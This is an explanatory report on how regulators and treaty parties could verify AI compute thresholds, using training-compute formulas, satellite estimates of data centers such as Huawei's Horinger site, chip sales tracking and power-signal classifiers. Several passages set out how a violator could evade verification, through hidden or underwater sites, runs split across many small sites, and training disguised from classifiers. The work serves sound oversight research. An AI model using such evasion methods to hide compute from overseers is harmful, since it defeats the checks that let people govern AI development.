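# Verifying Compute and Capability Triggers in AI Regulation and Treaties

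## What a regulatory trigger is and what it means to verify one from outside

Laws on advanced AI usually apply only to some AI models. Most models are small or do one narrow job, and it would be pointless to require a developer to test whether a program that sorts photographs could help someone make weapons. A law or treaty therefore needs a trigger, which is a measurable fact that, once established, places obligations on a model or its developer. Depending on the text, the developer might have to notify an agency, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, or refrain from training it.

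Triggers of this sort are common outside AI. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number is easy to state and separates the few platforms that lawmakers worry about from the rest, though it doesn't mark the point where harm begins.

Lawmakers and researchers have mostly discussed two kinds of trigger for AI. A compute trigger is set at an amount of computation, and a capability trigger is set at what a model can do in tests. Either way, someone has to determine whether a given model has crossed the threshold, and the developer, who knows best, may have an incentive to say it has not. This is why there is interest in external verification, which means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making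 it.

The best-known triggers are compute triggers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. Developers have since passed both thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations in December 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had already reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

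### Training compute and two ways to calculate it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Computing capacity, by contrast, is the number of operations per second that a set of chips could perform, whatever their owner uses them for. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; capacity is then closer to the car's top speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold,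 which is why large training runs use thousands of chips at once.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of calculation. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, with repeats counted each time. The 6 reflects the about six operations that training performs per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition as the data passes forward through the network, and roughly four more as the training program works backward to calculate how the parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter acts on every token. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training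 tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each, U is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data) and L is the length of the run in seconds. The Commission applies this formula to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10²³ FLOP.

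A developer can use whichever of the two methods is more convenient, but the choice matters more to an outsider because the methods need different inputs. Parameter and token counts are often trade secrets and leave no physical trace, whereas chips and running time leave evidence in sales records, electricity use and cloud bills. Utilisation is harder to establish, and someone who assumes 50% when the truth is 30% will overestimate the run's compute by two thirds. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. An Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Still, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, an outsider who knows the chips and the time can calculate an upper limit.

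Sources also disagree about which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a broad mass of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute (a figure from before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning). The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count if the developer discards the results. Two identical blocks of chip time can therefore be counted differently depending on what the developer later did with the output, and no meter on a chip could distinguish them.

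The guidelines also accept estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took slightly more than 10²⁵. This margin hardly matters for a model far above or below the threshold.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do a specified thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. To turn this into a legal trigger, a regulator would need a set of tasks, a way of scoring the answers and a pass mark. For instance, testers might ask the model for help with each step of producing a dangerous virus, have biologists grade the answers,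 and treat the trigger as met if the model gives a novice substantially more help than textbooks and a search engine would.

Capability triggers are attractive because the ability to help with a biological weapon is much closer to what worries governments than a count of arithmetic operations. By early 2025, developers used capability thresholds more than any other kind in their own safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But capability has no equivalent of the two formulas above. A score depends on both the tester and the model, and the tester needs access to the model to produce it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that it is far harder for an evaluation to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

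### Why regulators like compute

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator:

- It tracks risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its error rate. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
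- It is easy to measure, being a single number that follows from a model's specifications or from hardware records.
- It is hard to circumvent. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. Better methods do lower the compute needed, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress and not as evasion.
- Developers know it early. A large run costs millions of dollars, so they estimate its size before they start.
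- Outsiders can verify it.
- It tracks cost. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone.

Some proponents of compute triggers want compute used only as an initial filter, because they consider it a crude proxy for risk. They also argue that outsiders can check it, since a company renting out chips can log how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code, training data or model design. Checking a capability, by contrast, may require access to those details, which developers guard.

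This argument seems right about chip time, but it is unclear how far it extends. Heim and Koessler write in their abstract, without qualification, that external actors can verify training compute. In the body of the paper, they write only that measurements would "ideally" be verifiable by diverse outsiders, through protocols that protect proprietary information. The only kind of outsider they discuss at any length is the compute provider, which already has records of the customer's usage.

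### Three claims inside "compute is verifiable"

The phrase "compute is verifiable" conflates claims about capacity, use and a model. A data center with 25,000 H100 chips running at half their peak 16-bit speed could perform slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

To measure capacity, an inspector could count an owner's chips, or an analyst could estimate their number from outside. Either would then know that the owner could carry out a training run above the old American threshold.

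The chip count doesn't show how the owner used the chips. It would be the same whether the owner used the 100 days to train one very large model, to train ten models a tenth of the size, or to answer people's questions with a model trained somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its operators use it.

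Even if records prove that a developer's chips carried out a single run of 10²⁶ operations, they don't show which model the run produced. The developer could submit a weaker model for testing, and the parameter file would contain no trustworthy count of the operations used to train it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats three tasks separately: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that an evaluation is authentic, which includes making sure that the testers have the right model.

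Rules differ in how many of these claims they depend on. Besides its training threshold, Executive Order 14110 required reporting of computing clusters above a certain capacity, and a verifier needs only the facts about capacity to check that requirement. The EU threshold applies to a particular model, so a full check has to connect the chips, the training run and the finished model. A ban on all training above some size is harder still to verify, because the verifier must also be confident that there are no undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues observe that a violator will pick the route least likely to be discovered, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false report about a known data center 90% of the time but find a hidden one only 20% of the time, a rational violator hides the data center, and the scheme's real detection rate is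 nearer 20% than 90%.

### Who does the checking

A verifier is whoever checks the claim. How much of this a verifier can establish depends on who they are, and three verifiers with very different powers appear often in the literature.

A regulator can compel disclosure. The European Commission may demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A regulator with such powers can ask for parameter counts instead of inferring them from electricity bills, and a developer who refuses or lies runs a legal risk. But the regulator initially receives only the developer's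 own account, and external verification in the strict sense still requires independent evidence to check it against.

A cloud provider can supply some of that evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how compute providers already collect usage data for billing, managing their machines and meeting service agreements, and suggests that they could probably tell from this data whether a customer is training a model or deploying one. If a customer declared that its chips had trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider could compare this with its usage records. These records show how much computing capacity the customer had and, more roughly, how the customer used it. They give little evidence of which model the customer produced, because the provider's discretion about code and data made the arrangement acceptable to customers. A developer can also split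 its work among several providers, none of which would see the whole unless they pooled their reports. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider to supply records.

A rival state has no legal power over the developer and no access to its invoices, so it has to rely on what it can observe or negotiate. Observation includes espionage, which Baker and colleagues list as a possible layer of verification. States have long practice at it and may not need anyone's permission, but its effectiveness is unclear and third parties have trouble checking the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that shows what access a state might have to negotiate. Parties would accept continuous on-site checks of total chip use at declared clusters, operators would declare their workloads, and a treaty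 body would coordinate rerunning those workloads to check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about this approach because physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. For example, inspectors can count chips by hand. But the other government has to let them in, and it may worry about the theft of its models even if it is complying. Heim and Koessler's argument is much weaker here because it depends on a provider with usage records and a reason to share them, and the US government has no right to see the records of a data center in Inner Mongolia.

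## Estimating computing capacity from satellites, power and chip sales

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, with the combined speed of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI had no access to the site and worked mainly from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment. Estimates like this are accurate enough for some purposes, but someone has to find the site first, and the analysts have to know which chips its owner could buy.

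### From a photograph to a chip count

A satellite search for data centers begins with a lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. An AI data center usually has cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse of the same size would rarely have all three.

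Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) catalogued 13 American sites this way, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later the list had 99 sites, and Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of world capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The estimate is this uncertain even though most owners aren't hiding anything.

The next step is to measure the cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much electricity the building can use. In images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's type, fans and floor area to the heat it can remove. Then:

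IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers. The division accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling also removes.

Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

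Most sites can't be checked this exactly. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, and Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But the model may do worse on new sites, because the analysts had adjusted it using those same reference figures after larger initial errors.

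Permits and company statements provide a further check. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air pollution permit that lists its backup diesel generators, and the generators' total output is often close to the site's peak power demand. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Company statements are less reliable on their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between images and announcements at both a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis.

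The method can also fail badly. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

The last step converts power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

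The overhead covers the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch uses a factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of the site's IT power. Photographs don't show the type of chip, so unless the owner has disclosed it, Epoch infers it from the chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives the site's computing capacity, which Epoch states in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

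Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from satellite images. Epoch's results answer much of the objection about power but not the one about chip type, because information about chip type comes from sales data.

### The Horinger estimate

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the north zone because it has few cooling towers, and AI servers need more cooling than ordinary ones, since they tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

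A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites signs of activity. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Cars were also parked in front of one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

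Epoch then multiplied the power figures by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development area, which left 170 MW for the three buildings. Assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after they are sold, Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100. As a check, they noted that 105,000 would be about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March. The number is therefore possible, but a count half as large would have passed the same check.

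The 90% confidence interval for the Horinger site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This is wider than the usual error of the cooling model, presumably because the analysts also had to infer how full the racks were and which chips were in them. The estimate is still precise enough for some comparisons. Even at the top of the range, Horinger has less than a tenth of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch estimates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

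### What capacity says about training

The hardware formula from the previous section turns this capacity into training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article from an industry research firm, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs performs 3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ per chip. If Huawei ran all 105,000 chips for 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

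105,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At this rate, a training run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half days. It would take between two and eight days across Epoch's interval, so the site could produce a model above the threshold even at the slowest rate. The uncertainty matters more for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the amount used to train the leading models of late 2026. That would take about a year on the central estimate, but seven months at one end of the interval and more than two years at the other.

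The 40% utilisation rate is an assumption, so a verifier can't use it to set a limit that Huawei couldn't have exceeded. With perfect utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic and the top of Epoch's interval, the 90-day total rises to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than eight times the figure above. That limit is much higher than any likely training run.

Capacity also does not show that any training run took place. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training models and running them, and the campus probably has many users.

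A low capacity estimate is more conclusive than a high one. A site with 100 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a verifier who trusted the count could ignore the site, as long as it was not combining its computing power with other sites.

### Counting chips from manufacture and sale

Satellites can detect a data center's heat but can't identify the chips inside, so the Horinger estimate would be wrong if Huawei had installed chips other than its own. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Epoch's figures for Horinger imply about 480. If the three operating buildings contained hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, their 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch's interval. There is no sign of this at Horinger, but to rule it out, an outsider would have to know where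 Nvidia's chips had gone.

Chips are easier to count at the factory than in use, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use this concentration by having its parties collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with each country's declarations. The reasoning is that even a secret government project probably got its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

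Analysts already make rough estimates of this kind without treaty powers. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Cottier and Bye use a figure of about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's numbers after allowing for another quarter of sales. Analysts can also use the supply of scarce inputs to set an upper limit on production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

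The records become less informative after the first sale. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The figure of a million is a guess, since nobody has done the further tracing. A verifier also can't tell from an owner's name which building the chips are in.

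Smuggling makes sales records less reliable about where chips are, though not about how many exist. Nvidia's records might correctly show 10,000 chips sold to a company in Southeast Asia that has since shipped them to China. Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, and Epoch considers it almost certain that the real total is higher.

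These quantities are large enough to matter for a treaty. Someone who gathered 300,000 H100s in one place and ran them for 90 days at 40% utilisation could do a training run of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as large as those behind the leading models.

The total for China remains uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One adds up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented Western cloud capacity to reach about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from the computing that Chinese companies need and reaches about 2.8 million. The second estimate offers only limited support for the first, because it was published a day later by a colleague who knew the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

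Estimates based on counting buildings agree even less. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They attribute this to a lack of public accounts and to primary sources that are mostly in Chinese. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is a private company, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Their own count, which SemiAnalysis sells to clients, is more than 24 gigawatts across over 1,000 facilities.

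This count covers data centers of every kind, and many have empty space. At roughly 1,500 watts per chip, based on Epoch's figures for Horinger, 24 gigawatts could power 16 million Ascend chips, about ten times as many as Huawei had sold. In a country with more data center space than chips to fill it, an analyst who relied on power capacity alone would far overestimate computing capacity. Counting chips gives a better estimate there, despite smuggling.

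### Finding undeclared data centers

So far, analysts have known where to look. A government breaking a treaty would show them only the sites it had declared and try to hide any others.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to find hidden data centers. Suppliers of generators, chillers and other specialized parts have delivery records. News reports and social media posts may reveal construction work, and infrared images may show unexplained heat. They also suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear plants. In a declared data center, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

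How well such methods work depends mostly on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite tests of a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They attribute the difference to cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have even one. Smaller sites can use cooling equipment that is also common on hospitals and supermarkets.

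The table combines their analysis with the time each size of site would need to reach the EU threshold, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A large site, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 1 month |
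| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

A site at the limit of what the program could detect would therefore need only a month to exceed the EU threshold. This limit comes from a single open study of sites whose owners weren't hiding them. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, while an owner who put the cooling underground might keep a site of 10 MW or much larger from being detected this way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would flag about a thousand by mistake in a search of a million, and inspectors would have to check each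 one.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Drawing nearly the same power day and night distinguishes a data center from an office, but not from a cryptocurrency mine or some factories. A site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. The verifier also needs the electricity company's help, which a government hiding a data center is unlikely to allow. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a government might not use the grid at all, since a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

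Detection gets harder each year as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart put the growth in computing per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for three years, a 10 MW site would hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks, without giving off any more heat for satellites to detect.

A secret underwater data center would be difficult to repair. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW it would need, and the sea would cool it. But when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and nobody could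 open a sealed capsule to clean a cable connector. A state could install spare connections instead, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

Teague and colleagues doubt that satellites would detect the heat of a working capsule outside shallow, calm water. Construction would be more visible. Building a capsule takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. Only perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables, and they carry transponders that reveal their position. Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are a more likely way to cheat.

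None of this work gives a probability that a verifier would find a particular covert site. Koopmanschap and Barten grade each method at four sizes of facility, and Teague and colleagues call underwater evasion comparatively unlikely. Combining the methods' chances of finding a site as if they were independent would overstate the odds of detection. A small site has less cooling equipment, a lower electricity bill and fewer employees who might talk, so the sites that satellites miss are also the ones that other methods are likely to miss. Three methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a site would together have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) if they were independent, but a lower chance if they tended to miss the same sites.

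### Spreading a training run over many sites

Until recently, small sites were mostly useless for large training runs, so it mattered less that they were hard to find. When developers train a model on many chips, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model, processes different data, and shares its proposed changes with the other groups after every step. This takes so much communication that developers prefer to keep the chips close together, with very fast connections.

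Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, each group of chips takes many training steps alone before the groups combine their results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a later version called Streaming DiLoCo cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with little loss of quality. The tests used models with billions of parameters, so it is less certain how well the method would work for the largest models. Google has trained large models across several data centers, but over its own very fast network.

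Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government under a treaty could split a training run across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, instead of building one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the smallest site that Clymer's program found reliably. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30% (their illustrative figure), a determined state could afford it. A verifier could then no longer dismiss a small site because it would take too long to complete the run by itself.

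A very low limit doesn't entirely solve the problem. The draft treaty would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft, later looked for ways around this limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a violator who collects thousands of chips in groups, each just below the limit, and connects them over the internet. The draft already prohibits this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

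MIRI's solution was to limit memory as well, to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This restricts older chips more than the speed limit does, because they have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 Nvidia A100s would fit under the speed limit, but only 16 of the 80-gigabyte version would fit under the memory limit. According to MIRI's simulations, the change would nearly double the cost of a secret network and force its owner to use five times as many groups of chips. The owner would need tens of thousands of groups, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks someone would almost certainly report the network.

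That seems plausible for a run of the largest size, though the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments. It is less reassuring about the 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Those sites would be illegal and far above the registration limit, but they would need a much smaller staff, and hiding 20 buildings may be easier than keeping tens of thousands of small sites secret.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic about a related problem, detecting developers who split up their workloads to avoid regulation. But their method relies on what cloud providers can observe, so it would not help against a government that owned all of its hidden sites.

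### Tracking chips instead of buildings

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than data centers. They argue that if 5,000 chips in an ordinary building can contribute to a violation, it is better to follow the chips from the factory than to search for the building. Also, when they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Opening every data center above 5 MW to inspection would therefore cover hundreds or thousands of irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories were necessary for making AI chips.

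They would still monitor construction, and they think watching data centers may be enough within one country, where the regulator faces a less determined opponent. Between rival countries, the two methods support each other. Inspectors who find an unexplained building with large cooling towers have reason to ask where its chips came from, and if they find a gap in the sales records, they have reason to look for a building.

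Chip tracking covers only chips made after the tracking begins. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip went to a monitored site, a verifier would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement took effect. By their rough estimate, about a million chips would be missing when that search began. If these chips were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The missing chips would gradually wear out and be hard to replace, but better training methods would meanwhile reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

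## Checking what a known data center was used for

Once inspectors have found a data center and counted its chips, they still have to find out what the chips did. Following every operation would be impractical and would expose the operator's secrets. Compute accounting is more modest. The operator declares what it used the chips for, the verifier confirms as much of the declaration as possible, and both sides then check whether the leftover chip time is enough for a violation. The operator passes if:

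possible operations − verified declared operations + measurement error < forbidden run

The first term is the most computation the chips could have performed during the period. The second includes only work the verifier has confirmed, so unchecked declarations count against the operator. Measurement error also counts against the operator, because an unsure verifier has to allow for the worst case.

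For example, the central estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is that it can perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the verifier can't explain 6% of this, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unaccounted for, which is more than the EU threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a run at that threshold, the verifier would have to explain more than 96% of the total. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 62% would be enough. Over a year, an unexplained 6% would add up to more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with several data centers could combine the unexplained compute from all of them.

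Some of the gap can have an innocent explanation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) distinguish the operations that a training calculation requires from those that the chips execute. A developer might declare 10²⁵ operations, using the formula 6 × P × D. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which raises the factor from 6 to about 8. If crashes then force the developer to repeat an eighth of the work, the chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer has applied the formula correctly, but its declaration omits 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. Operators would therefore have to declare repeated work too, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle such duplication.

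### Billing records

Cloud companies already have some of the necessary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could use them to audit a customer. The provider applies the hardware formula to its bills and its logs of which chips the customer had, using a default utilisation value if it hasn't measured utilisation. It then adds up the customer's jobs and checks the total against the hours billed. This produces a FLOP figure for each customer without revealing anything about the code or the model.

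Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of this general kind on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are only concepts. Ansari rates billing records "currently deployable", although they miss developers' own chips and work split among several providers. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and none has set up an independent technical check.

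### Recognizing training from power and network signals

A verifier can look for physical signs that the chips were used for training. When a chip runs a finished model, it passes data forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass and then a parameter update, during which power use briefly dips. In a large cluster, the chips also pause to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Researchers have looked for these patterns inside the chip, on its power cable and at the building's electricity meter.

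*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use, none of which reveal anything about the model or its data. Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads it had not learned from. The method also assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware.

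Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

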